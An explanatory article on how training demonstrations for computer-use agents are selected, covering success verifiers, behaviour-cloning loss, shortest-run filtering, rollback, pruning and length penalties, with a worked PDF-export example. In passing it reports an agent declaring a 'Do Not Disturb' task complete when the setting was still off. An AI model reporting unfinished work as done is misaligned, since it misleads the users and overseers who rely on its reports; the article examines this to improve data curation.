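# Curating demonstrations for computer-use agents: shortest successful runs and minimal human intervention

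## What does a computer-use agent learn from a recorded run?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions, so in principle it can operate any program that a person can. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, and teach it much of the skill by imitation. Training on recordings of completed tasks makes the model more likely to take the recorded action when it meets a similar screen.

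One policy for selecting recordings keeps only the successful run with the fewest actions for each task. Another limits human help during recording by letting the agent work alone until it fails, and only then having a person correct it. Both policies save effort and produce tidy examples, but they also determine what is left out of the agent's training data. Knowing what a recording contains and how training uses it helps explain the effect of these omissions.

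### The loop of screenshot, reasoning and action

A computer-use agent works in a loop. It receives a screenshot, writes its reasoning about what to do next, and issues an action. The computer executes the action, and the agent receives a new screenshot. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches its step limit.

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent with openly released weights, gives a notation for each step. At step *t*, the agent receives the task instruction *x*, the current screenshot *o<sub>t</sub>* and a history *h<sub>t</sub>*, and responds with reasoning *r<sub>t</sub>* and an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The history covers only a limited window of recent responses, because otherwise the input would grow with every step. The action is a short line of code. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of tools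 and data for training such agents, uses twelve commands, including clicking at given coordinates, typing a string, pressing a key combination, waiting, and ending the task with "success" or "failure".

Each recorded step contains the screen before the action, the action with its coordinates or text, and usually some reasoning. A step is easy to turn into a training example. In a prompt from *Video2GUI* (2026), which builds training data for these agents, the model receives a screenshot, a goal and the list of previous actions, and must predict the next action, with the recorded action as the correct answer.

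A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions from one attempt. A rollout is a trajectory produced by running an agent. A demonstration is any trajectory, from a person or an agent, used as an example to imitate, so a rollout becomes a demonstration once somebody selects it for training.

The measured length of a trajectory depends a little on the unit. In *UI-Mate*, the Tencent team counts responses, and a single response can contain several actions, which the computer executes without taking a new screenshot between them. The example that follows counts individual actions.

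### Four runs of one task

Suppose the instruction is to save an open spreadsheet as a PDF in a folder named Reports.

Run A takes 6 actions. The agent opens the File menu, chooses "Export As", chooses the PDF option, types the folder and file name into the dialog, presses Enter, and declares the task done.

Run B takes eight actions. The first five are the same as in run A, but before declaring success, the agent opens the file manager and then the Reports folder, where it sees the PDF.

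Run C takes 11 actions. With the File menu open, the agent clicks "Close" by mistake and the spreadsheet disappears. The agent takes four actions to undo this. It opens the File menu again, finds the list of recent documents, reopens the spreadsheet and returns to the File menu. It then proceeds as in run A.

In run D, the agent gets stuck at the save dialog. A person takes over for two steps, picking the right folder and typing the name, and then the agent finishes.

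All four runs leave the same PDF in the same folder.

### Where the recordings come from

Some recordings show people doing their own work. Wang and colleagues built a tool that runs in the background on a person's computer and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen. A typical task produces thousands of low-level events, so fixed rules merge them. A string of key presses becomes one typing action, and mouse movements are reduced to the start and end of a click or drag. The software pairs each click with a frame from before the mouse began to move, because a frame from the instant of the click would show the pointer already on the correct button and reveal the answer. The resulting dataset has 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps, and the team chose not to require flawless runs from its annotators.

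Companies want such data enough to collect it from their own staff. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) describes a tool that Meta announced in April 2026 to log employees' keystrokes and clicks as examples for its agents. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against it, and Meta then allowed staff to pause the logging or ask for an exemption. Later in June, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the company would pause the programme.

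Agents can also generate runs at a scale that human annotators could not match. Many projects combine these runs with human recordings. *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that manual collection produces good trajectories but is prohibitively expensive, while automated exploration is cheap but noisy. *UI-Mate* also combines filtered rollouts with human recordings, partly because rollouts are skewed towards tasks that current agents can already do.

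### Success verifiers and success filtering

Many rollouts fail, so a program, model or person has to judge whether each run completed its task. This judge is called a success verifier, and success filtering keeps only the runs it passes.

Verifiers use different kinds of evidence. A script can inspect the computer after the run to check whether Reports contains a PDF with the right content. A model acting as judge reads the screenshots and actions. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, argue that a judge should return two separate verdicts. The outcome verdict is yes or no, based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score, from 0 to 1, rates how well the agent carried out each part. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page and has no password gets full process credit and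 still fails on outcome. Success filtering usually uses only the outcome verdict.

When a judge wrongly passes a failed run (a false positive), that run joins the examples to imitate. Rosset and colleagues found false-positive rates of at least 45% and 22% for two earlier model judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, and between 1% and 8% for their own. A false negative discards a good run. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual audit of the checking scripts in a widely used desktop test, which found no false positives among the runs the scripts had passed but did find valid runs they had rejected. In one, the agent had to name a photograph after the mountain in it and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was missing from the script's list of acceptable names. In another, the agent typed shell commands instead of using the menus. Such errors mostly affect unusual routes to a correct result,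 so filtering with these scripts would reduce the variety of methods in the data as well as the number of runs.

Recent verifiers that developers use to produce or filter training data vary a good deal in how closely they match human judgement:

| Source | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CUA-Universe* (2026) | Model judge, 960 runs across 16 applications | 97.0% agreement after reweighting; 5.2% of rejected runs were full successes |
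| *ANCHOR* (2026) | Model judge, 100 runs | 87% agreement |
| *SCALECUA* (2026), a different project from that of Liu and colleagues | Scripted judges, 160 runs | 82.5% agreement |

The rows use different samples and definitions of success, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do suggest that training runs described as "successful" are often only probably successful.

### What OSWorld measures

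Those mountain photographs come from OSWorld, the usual benchmark for desktop agents. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks in real applications such as a web browser, an email program and an office suite, all running inside a virtual machine that the tester can reset. Each task has an instruction, a prepared starting state and its own checking script. The agent repeats the loop of screenshots and actions until it stops or runs out of steps, and the script then checks the resulting files and settings.

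In 2024, people completed about 72% of OSWorld tasks and the best model completed 12%. Agents have since passed the human figure on OSWorld-Verified, a cleaned-up edition of the benchmark. The top score in August 2026 was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Failing marks still call for some caution, because *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 57 OSWorld runs marked as failures and found that the agent had solved the task in 8 of them.

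The original benchmark's tasks are also short. A typical one takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor benchmark. The successor has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. When it was released, the best agent completed 20.6% of them in full. The leaderboard site Steel.dev has since listed a score of 41.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but with modified tasks and grading.

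The original OSWorld scores the end state, so an agent that behaves as in run A would get the same score on the PDF task as one that behaves as in run B or C, with no extra credit for looking in the folder.

### The behaviour-cloning loss

Behaviour cloning means training a model to predict the demonstrated action from the task, the history and the current screen. The training procedure adjusts the model to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. For a single demonstration the loss is

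$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t, o_t)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's adjustable parameters and *T* for the number of steps in the run. *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *h<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability the model gives to the recorded action *a<sub>t</sub>*, given the task *x*, the history *h<sub>t</sub>* and the screenshot *o<sub>t</sub>*. Because of the minus sign, a higher probability gives a lower loss. A step adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gives the recorded click a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. Training adjusts *θ* to lower the total loss over all the kept demonstrations.

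The formula is older than computer-use agents. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on learning the video game StarCraft II from recorded matches, uses nearly the same sum and notes its similarity to training a language model. In *UI-Mate* the loss covers all the text in the response, so the model learns to reproduce the reasoning as well as the action. The reasoning appears to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained directly on recorded screens and actions, the model completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks, and they credit added reasoning with much of the later improvement. Human recordings do not include the person's reasoning, so in both projects another model wrote it afterwards.

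Filtering fits into the same formula as a weight on each run. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, sets it out this way: successful runs keep a positive weight and failed runs get zero. With a weight *w*(*τ*) of 1 for a kept trajectory *τ* and 0 for a discarded one, the total becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau} w(\tau) \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid x, h_t, o_t)$$

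A run with zero weight adds nothing to the sum. Suppose one agent succeeds in five of five attempts and another in five of 500, and the five kept runs are identical. The two datasets then give the same loss and train the same model. No term in the formula lowers the probability of what the second agent did in its 495 failures. Reinforcement learning can learn from failures as well as successes. In its second training stage, *UI-Mate* keeps both for the same task and learns from the contrast. *Agent Q* (2024), an earlier paper on web agents, found that imitating filtered runs generally did worse than methods that learn from both.

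In the spreadsheet task, the choice of runs determines what an idealised model that fits its data perfectly would learn. Its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the kept runs. Runs A and B are identical up to the fifth action. If the dataset holds equal numbers of each, the model should stop at that point half the time and open the file manager the other half. With only run A in the data, the probability of checking goes to zero. With equal numbers of A, B and C, the model learns to click "Close" a third of the time when it first opens the File menu. Run C is also the only example of what to do once the spreadsheet has vanished. The person's two actions in run D count towards the loss in the same way as the agent's own, unless somebody has labelled them.

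A real model trains on thousands of tasks and carries habits from one to another, so its behaviour will not follow these fractions exactly. It is unclear how much carries over. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) argues that a model that copies raw actions learns correlations specific to a page and misses the strategy that made the demonstration work. The Tencent team varies wallpapers, desktop layouts and application settings between runs to keep the model from relying on incidental features of the screen.

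Success filtering keeps all four runs, so it doesn't determine which one an agent should imitate. A preference for short runs favors A, but a user who has lost files to a failed export might well prefer B. Run C contains the only bad click and the only repair in the set, and in run D the agent did not reach the result alone. The loss doesn't determine which run to imitate either, because it is equally low for a perfect copy of any of them.

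## How is the shortest successful run chosen, and what does that gain?

Shortest-success filtering settles the choice by length, so in the spreadsheet example it keeps run A and discards the other three.

The main reason to choose the shortest successful run is to save time and money. An agent calls a large model at every step, and those calls take up most of its time. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed two open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which a person with basic computer skills could do in under 30 seconds. Agent S2 spent 76% to 96% of its time on planning and review, depending on the application, and less than 2% on average on clicks and keystrokes. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because each prompt contained the history of all earlier steps.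 GTA1 cost $2.43 per task on average.

Many of the extra steps were repetition. When GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine, it spent 72 of its 100 steps in loops, often misclicking near the tab bar instead of in the settings page. In its failed runs of more than 50 steps, such loops made up 66% of all steps. Success filtering drops failed runs, but an agent can escape a loop and still succeed, and then the whole loop enters the training data.

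A developer can get short examples in several ways, and these produce different data. The developer can have a person write down the shortest route, sample several runs and keep the shortest, rewind a run that went wrong, or delete steps from a finished one.

### Writing down the minimal path

Abhyankar and colleagues wrote a minimal path for every OSWorld task. Most tasks come with a source, such as a forum answer explaining how to change a browser setting. Two computer science graduate students translated each source into OSWorld's actions. When a task had no source or an unclear one, they worked out the steps themselves and compared the result with the benchmark's reference file. They went through the tasks twice, checked each other's work, and carried out every path by hand in the virtual machine to confirm that the scoring script passed it.

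"Minimal" here means the fewest steps that two students could find. They could use keyboard shortcuts, but outside the operating-system tasks they avoided scripts unless the source used one, since an ordinary user would not write a macro to edit a spreadsheet. An agent that writes one can finish in fewer steps than the students did.

The dataset gives two versions of the path for each task. The single-action version counts every action as a step. The grouped version combines actions into one step if a user could carry them all out correctly from the same screenshot, such as clicking a text field, typing into it and pressing Enter. Tasks in the spreadsheet program average 13.2 single actions but only 4.5 groups, while tasks in the image editor GIMP average 2.8 single actions and 2.0 groups.

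Since OSWorld gives no credit for looking inside the Reports folder, a path written this way would leave that check out.

Human paths are also used to limit how long an agent may try. Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, built 100 phone task templates that combine several smaller jobs, with an average optimal length of 14.05 steps. They stopped an agent once it had used about twice as many steps as the human-annotated path. They also counted redundant actions beyond the minimal sequence as a type of failure, which they called over-execution. Such actions can spoil a result as well as delay it. In one example, an agent asked to turn on Bluetooth doesn't notice that it has succeeded and keeps pressing the switch, turning Bluetooth on and off.

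Writing paths by hand takes a lot of skilled work, so it is more practical for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks than for a training set of a hundred thousand.

### A success rate weighted for efficiency

With a minimal path for every task, Abhyankar and colleagues could score agents on efficiency as well as success. Their weighted efficiency score (WES) is

$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{T_i^{\text{human}}}{T_i^{\text{agent}}}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar{T}_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

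*n* is the number of tasks, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the agent completed task *i* and 0 if it failed. The first bracket gives each success partial credit equal to the length of the human path divided by the length of the agent's run. If run A is the minimal path for the PDF task, run A scores 1, run B scores 6/8 (0.75), and run C scores 6/11 (about 0.55). The second bracket penalizes steps wasted on failures, where *T̄*<sub>fail</sub> is the average length of the failed runs and *S* is the agent's step limit. An agent that reaches the step limit in every failed run gets a total score of zero, regardless of its successes.

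The team scored 16 agents with published runs. The best, Agent S2 using Google's Gemini 2.5 model, completed 41.4% of tasks. Its weighted score was 15.6% against the single-action paths and 9.6% against the grouped ones. These agents date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, when the top success rates were less than half of today's.

From these figures Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They divided 41.4 by 15.6 and by 9.6, but the quotients are not ratios of steps because the weighted scores include the penalty for failed runs. If Agent S2's failed runs used 25 of the 50 allowed steps on average, the second bracket would be 0.5 and the first would have to be 31.2%. The successful runs would then have an average efficiency of about 75%, or roughly a third more steps than the human path. If the failed runs used only 10 steps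 on average, the successful runs would have needed about twice the human number. Agents of that generation were clearly inefficient, but by the score's own measure their successful single-action runs took less than 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

The penalty can also change how agents rank. InfantAgent completed 35.0% of tasks and got a weighted score of 8.4%, while UI-TARS-72B-DPO completed 23.7% and got a weighted score of 11.0%. A user who mainly wants the work done would prefer InfantAgent, despite its lower weighted score.

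### Sampling several runs and keeping the shortest

The simplest automatic method needs only an agent and a success verifier. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting state, and the shortest run that passes the verifier becomes the demonstration. If no run passes, the task yields no demonstration.

Selection becomes stricter as the number of attempts per task grows. Suppose half of an agent's attempts at the PDF task fail and the other half divide evenly between runs A, B and C. Success filtering would keep the three kinds of run in equal numbers. With eight attempts, shortest-success filtering would choose run A about 77% of the time, run B 19% and run C 4%. With 32 attempts, it would choose run A more than 99% of the time. A developer who runs more attempts to solve harder tasks therefore removes more of the variety from the easier ones. More attempts also make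 it more likely that some run will be short only by luck.

The rule has advantages besides speed. Success filtering alone keeps eight runs of a task that the agent solves in all eight attempts, but only one run of a task that it solves once. Keeping only the shortest leaves one run per solved task, so easy tasks no longer contribute more runs than hard ones. It also reduces the influence of needlessly long runs on training, since an 11-step run adds almost twice as many terms to the behaviour-cloning loss as a six-step run of the same task. Because runs are compared only within a task, a difficult task whose shortest successful run takes 60 steps stays in the data, whereas a fixed limit on length would remove it.

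The same method exists for written reasoning. In its January 2025 report on the Kimi k1.5 model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described "shortest rejection sampling". The team sampled eight answers to each question and fine-tuned the model on the correct answer with the shortest text. Success verifiers have more to check in computer use, because leaving out a click can affect more than the answer, for example by leaving a file unsaved.

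### Going back to a snapshot and trying again

Sampling whole runs is wasteful when tasks are long, because one wrong click near the end can ruin a run whose first 40 steps were fine. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses the good steps from such runs.

Their agent works in a virtual machine, and the system saves snapshots of it at stable points during the run. When the run fails verification or the system detects inefficiency, a model acting as a detector examines the recording, the verifier's output and the state of the machine. It estimates the earliest step at which the run went off course and writes feedback describing the problem. The system then restores the latest valid snapshot from before that step. The agent keeps the steps up to the snapshot, discards the rest, and continues with the feedback as a hint. The feedback must not reveal the solution, so the detector may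 not supply click coordinates or exact commands. The cycle repeats until the run passes verification or no retries remain.

Only the most efficient successful branch becomes training data. For run C, this would mean going back to just before the click on "Close" and choosing "Export As" instead. The finished demonstration would have the same six actions as run A. It would not show the spreadsheet being closed and reopened, or that the agent had needed a second attempt.

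Yu and colleagues don't define "most efficient", which could mean the fewest steps, actions or tokens, or the least time. The detector prompt they print covers only failed runs, so it is also unclear how the system detects inefficiency in a successful run.

The experiment compared the method with a baseline that started over after each failure, with the same number of retries. Each test task combined smaller operations, which allowed control over its difficulty. On tasks with five operations in one application, the share of tasks that ended in a successful run rose from 74.0% with the baseline to 95.4% with the method. It rose from 14.6% to 49.8% with 40 operations across three applications, and from zero to 18.7% with 50 operations across eight applications. The baseline also ran in what the paper calls "naive environments", so rollback may not explain the whole difference. Still, the gain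 is large, especially in relative terms on the long tasks, where successful runs are scarcest. That gain comes from finding more successful runs, and the experiment doesn't compare training on the most efficient branch with training on any other successful branch.

### Deleting steps from a finished run

Pruning means deleting steps judged unnecessary from a run. It needs no new attempts at the task, but someone has to decide which steps were unnecessary, and that can be hard to tell from a recording.

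*EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed rules for shortening a successful run. The system stores successful runs as procedures that an agent can replay when the same kind of task returns, without planning every step again. It doesn't train a model on them. After a run passes its check, a model receives the list of steps and selects the ones to keep. The prompt allows it to drop exploratory clicks, corrections that a later step undid or overwrote, needless waits and failed actions. The model may not invent, rewrite, combine or reorder actions, and it has to explain every deletion.

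Most of the difficulty comes from steps that make a later step possible. For example, an agent may begin by closing a sign-in prompt, a tip or a permission request. That click looks irrelevant to the task, but without it the prompt would still cover the button the agent needs next. The rules therefore treat a step as a possible dependency if the screen changes immediately after it or before the next step begins. The model can delete such a step only if it keeps a later action that reaches the same interface state independently.

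Because later steps depend on earlier ones, the mistaken click on "Close" in run C and the four actions that repair it must be kept or deleted together. If a pruner deletes all five, run A is left. If it deletes only the four repairs because they seem unrelated to exporting a PDF, the spreadsheet is no longer open when the remaining actions reach the export.

The two checking actions in run B are harder to classify. They change the screen, which is a reason to keep them under the dependency rule. But they contribute nothing to the PDF, and the prompt limits the selection to actions that are necessary and useful for reproducing the completed task. Either choice is defensible, though a pruner that looks for the shortest working procedure will delete them.

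Zhao and colleagues applied the rules to OSWorld-Verified runs and obtained 159 stored procedures. Pruning removed about 30% of the steps. An agent built on OpenAI's Codex then repeated the 159 tasks at a different screen resolution and completed 145 (91.2%). The median time fell from about four and a half minutes to a little over two, and the median number of tokens fell from about 572,000 to 20,370. Pruning contributed to these savings, but most came from replaying actions instead of reasoning about each one.

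Some of the 14 failures may have happened because clicks missed their targets at the new resolution, so they don't show how often pruning removed something important. In a comparison method, the agent saw the earlier run as an example and planned its own actions, and it succeeded about as often, at 91.8%. A success is also imperfect evidence that the pruned sequence was complete, since the system could use a model to repair individual steps during replay. Even so, rerunning a pruned procedure is a much better test than reading it. A developer who prunes training data could rerun the pruned procedures before using them.

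Replay would also reveal a mismatch that pruning can introduce into training data. Steps that follow a deleted action keep their original screenshots, which may still show that action's effects. In a pruned version of run C, the agent's second screenshot shows the spreadsheet after it was closed and reopened, which probably does no harm. But in a longer run, a screenshot might show a setting that a deleted action had changed, and the model would then learn from a sequence that could never occur. Rolling back avoids this because it returns the machine to its earlier state. Yu and colleagues give a similar reason for excluding abandoned branches, which they say would introduce "state-inconsistent supervision".

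### Rewarding short runs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer can prefer short runs without discarding the others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, did this for phone agents, which tap and swipe but otherwise work in the same loop as agents on a desktop. The agent attempts each task several times. A successful run would normally earn a reward *r* of 1 and a failed run 0. The team lowers the reward for successes that took longer than necessary:

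$$R = r\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{T-T_{\min}}{T}\right)$$

*T* is the length of the run, *T*<sub>min</sub> is the length of the shortest successful run of the same task, and *α*, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a run succeeds in 12 steps, the shortest success took 8, and *α* is 0.5. The 4 extra steps are a third of the run's length, and the penalty is half of that, so the reward is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. A failed run gets zero however short it is, and a successful run always gets more than 1 − *α*, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early.

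When *α* is 1, the reward for a success is *T*<sub>min</sub>/*T*. This is the same ratio the weighted efficiency score uses, but with the agent's own shortest successful run in place of the human path. No one has to write a reference path, and the standard becomes stricter whenever the agent finds a shorter one.

The length penalty's effect on training depends on the other runs in the group. The team's algorithm is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Actions in runs above the average become more likely, and actions in runs below it become less likely. Suppose the adjusted rewards are used directly in that calculation, with *α* at 0.5. Runs A, B and C then get rewards of 1, 0.875 and about 0.77. If the group also contains five failures, its average is about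 0.33, and all three successes are well above it. If the group consists only of runs A, B and C, the average is about 0.88, and the calculation gives run A +1.26, run B −0.08 and run C −1.18. Training would then slightly discourage the run that checked its work and strongly discourage the one that recovered from a mistake, although both succeeded. Without the length penalty, the three rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect on training. The preference for shorter runs is therefore strongest on tasks that the agent has already mastered.

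Xu and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a long run contributes more terms to the loss, so equal rewards would favour long runs. But the loss they print already divides each run's total by its length, which should cancel most of that bias. They also give a simpler reason, that users prefer an agent that finishes quickly.

They tested the length penalty separately by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, the full method completed 71.1% of tasks and the version without the penalty completed 69.1%, averaged over three runs. That difference is a little over two tasks, which means little without a measure of how much the three runs varied. Removing another part of the method, the replay of difficult successes, lowered the score much more, to 63.6%. Removing both lowered it to 58.5%, so the penalty may matter more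 when training is less stable. The version with the penalty more often finished in fewer steps at every level of task difficulty, including on tasks that both versions completed. On this benchmark, then, the penalty shortened runs without reducing success.

### A gentler weighting

Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success and Failure*, use length in a way that never discourages a successful run. Their method, LACL-GUI, gives each run a score *s*, the average change in the log-probability of its actions since the previous version of the model. The loss pushes this score up for successes and down for failures. Among the successes it pushes hardest on the runs whose scores are still low, since the model has learned least from those. The length preference is a small shift in the score of each successful run:

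$$\tilde{s} = s + \varepsilon\,(T-\mu)$$

*T* is the length of the run and *μ* is a weighted average length of the successes for that task. The adjustment raises the score of a run that is longer than average, so the loss treats it as already well learned and increases its likelihood less. A shorter run gets a lower score, and its likelihood increases more. The team set *ε* to 0.03, so if runs A and C had the same original score, run A would receive about 16% more weight for being five steps shorter, though run C would still become more likely.

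The method also compares each failed run with the shortest successful one, screenshot by screenshot, to find where they diverge. The loss then suppresses a failed run more strongly the more steps it took after that point. This suppresses nearly correct runs less, but it relies on the shortest run being a good guide to the correct route. If an agent took a different valid route and failed only at the last step, the method would treat its run as wrong almost from the start.

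Gu and colleagues tested the method on 222 OSWorld tasks, limiting each run to 50 steps. To compare lengths fairly, they looked only at tasks on which all three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model had the same outcome:

| Version of the model | Average steps in successful runs | Success rate on all 222 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.84 | 42.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on success alone | 9.13 | 47.3% |
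| With the LACL-GUI objective | 8.19 | 50.0% |

The length-aware objective made successful runs 10.3% shorter, but most of the shortening came earlier, when the model learned from success alone. That stage removed 10.71 of the 11.65 steps cut between the first version and the last. One likely reason is that every additional step is another chance to make a mistake or reach the limit, so training for success already tends to remove unnecessary steps.

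The team did not test the length term separately, so the 2.7-point rise in success can only be attributed to the objective as a whole, including its treatment of failures. The team also drew its training and evaluation tasks from the same set of 222 and reported the checkpoint that did best in evaluation, so the success rates are optimistic estimates for unfamiliar tasks. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, improved by 1.5 points.

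### Step counts and scores of current agents

Yu and colleagues measured steps, time and scores for a range of 2026 agents under the same test settings. They trained their own model, CUA-Master-27B, on runs they had selected, starting from Qwen-3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Agent | Steps, OSWorld-Verified | Minutes | Score | Steps, OSWorld 2.0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.1 | 9 | 86.3 | 102.4 | 64.2 |
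| Kimi K3 | 19.5 | 16 | 84.2 | 90.4 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6 | 10 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 59.0 |
| CUA-Master-27B | 19.0 | 8 | 80.2 | 86.9 | 36.9 |
| UI-Mate-27B | 23.7 | 8 | 77.6 | 121.8 | 24.0 |
| ScaleCUA-9B (2026) | 15.2 | 8 | 69.8 | not given | not given |
| EvoCUA-1.5-32B | 17.1 | 9 | 62.9 | 123.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 32.2 | 7 | 54.6 | 224.0 | 0.8 |

The figures are averages per task. The OSWorld 2.0 scores include partial credit, so they are higher than the share of workflows an agent completes in full.

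CUA-Master-27B took 19.0 steps on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 32.2 for its base model, and scored 25.6 points higher. But the team changed much more than the length of the examples. It trained the model on about 115,000 tasks, many of them built from operations found in instructional videos, and then used reinforcement learning on another 12,000. No experiment removes only the preference for efficient branches, so how much that preference contributed is unknown.

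The step counts also overstate how much shorter the successful runs became, because they include failed runs. An agent that gets stuck less often will have a lower average even if its successful runs stay the same length. As in *UI-Mate*, a single step can contain several actions, so these numbers can't be fairly compared with the single-action human paths. On OSWorld-Verified, the trained model used 38% fewer tokens than the base model but took eight minutes per task instead of seven. On the longer OSWorld 2.0 workflows, however, time fell from 1 hour 48 minutes to 1 hour 7 minutes.

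Across different agents, taking fewer steps doesn't consistently go with better results. On OSWorld-Verified, ScaleCUA-9B and EvoCUA-1.5-32B take the fewest steps of the agents in the table, but they score well below Claude Opus 5, which takes a few more. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 used about 22 more steps per task than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored five points higher.

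## When is the shortest successful run a bad example?

A single success shows that a route can work, but not how often it works. An agent that exports the spreadsheet and stops succeeds only if the export goes through. An agent that also opens the Reports folder afterwards can notice that the file is missing and export it again. Among several attempts at one task, some runs without this check will still succeed, and those will usually be the shortest. Keeping only the shortest success therefore favours runs in which the agent skipped a check and nothing went wrong.

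*Agentic Reward Modeling* describes an OSWorld run in which an agent had to switch on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu desktop. When the agent clicked the toggle, the menu closed and the desktop reappeared, perhaps because the menu timed out or the click missed. The agent declared success, but a second agent, the verifier, reopened the menu and found the setting still off. If the click had worked, the same actions would have made a short, clean demonstration with no sign that the last step was unreliable.

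### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two routes to the PDF. Run A's route skips the check, takes six steps and succeeds 60% of the time. Run B's route includes the check, takes eight steps and succeeds 95% of the time. The agent takes run B's route in 70% of its runs and run A's in the other 30%, so it succeeds in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 84.5% of runs. Suppose also that a model trained on selected runs reproduces the mix of routes in its data and succeeds on each route as often as the original agent.

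Keeping only successful runs helps a little. Unchecked successes make up 18% of all attempts and 21% of the successful ones, so the imitator takes the unchecked route less often than the original agent and succeeds 87.5% of the time.

Now suppose the developer samples eight runs per task and keeps the shortest success. An unchecked run is selected whenever at least one of the eight is an unchecked success, which has a probability of

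$$1-(1-0.18)^8 = 0.796$$

About 80% of the demonstrations are now unchecked, and the imitator succeeds only 67% of the time. It does much worse than the agent that produced the demonstrations, even though it was trained only on successes.

| Runs kept for training | Unchecked share | Imitator's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 30% | 84.5% |
| All successful runs | 21% | 87.5% |
| Shortest success of 2 | 34% | 83% |
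| Shortest success of 8 | 80% | 67% |
| Shortest success of 32 | 99.8% | 60% |
| Shortest of 8, after three further replays | 27% | 85% |

Sampling more attempts makes the result worse because selection gets stricter. The last row adds a reliability test, which counts a candidate only if the agent succeeds by the same route in three further attempts. Candidates without a check pass this test 22% of the time, and those with one pass 86% of the time. Three replays recover most of the lost performance, but the imitator still does slightly worse than with plain success filtering. Five replays would raise its success rate to 91%.

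If a user repeats failed attempts until one works, the unchecked route also takes more steps per success, an average of 10 compared with about 8.4 for the checking route. The unchecked route would have to succeed at least 71% of the time to match the checking route, and that ignores the effort of noticing that an attempt has failed.

These success rates are invented, and the calculation assumes independent attempts and a verifier that makes no mistakes. It may also make the checking route look better than it is. A check can raise success from 60% to 95% only if some runs include a repair, and those runs take more than eight steps. Filtering for length would favor checking runs in which the file was already there, so the imitator might learn to look in the folder but not what to do if it's empty.

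The effect disappears if the extra steps don't make success more likely. If both routes succeed equally often, choosing the shorter one just saves two steps. Extra steps can even lower reliability. For example, the agent in Wang and colleagues' paper sometimes reopened a closed browser tab with one keyboard shortcut and sometimes by working through the history menu. Wang and colleagues note that agents may fail on the harder solution, so the shortest run is probably also the safest in this case.

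Lucky runs aren't always short. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, classified between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model, as "Lucky Passes", which reached a correct result by a poor process. In some of these runs, the agent blindly retried similar actions until one worked, wasting an average of 11.4 steps per run. Preferring short runs would remove many runs of this kind. That preference does harm mainly when the steps missing from a short run would have caught an error.

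### Imitating good luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses a more general form of the same problem, in models that learn to act by imitating runs that reached a chosen score. Its simplest example is a game with three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half of the time, but its losses are so heavy that it averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but never gives exactly 1.

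If the data contains all three actions equally often and a developer keeps only the runs that scored 1, a third of those runs are gambles that won. A model that imitates them averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, while the safe action would have scored 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the filter removes every run in which the gamble lost.

Paster and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, imitation reaches a chosen outcome consistently if and only if selecting for that outcome doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's responses. In the PDF example, the export fails in some unchecked attempts but always works in the selected ones, so the model learns from examples in which checking is unnecessary.

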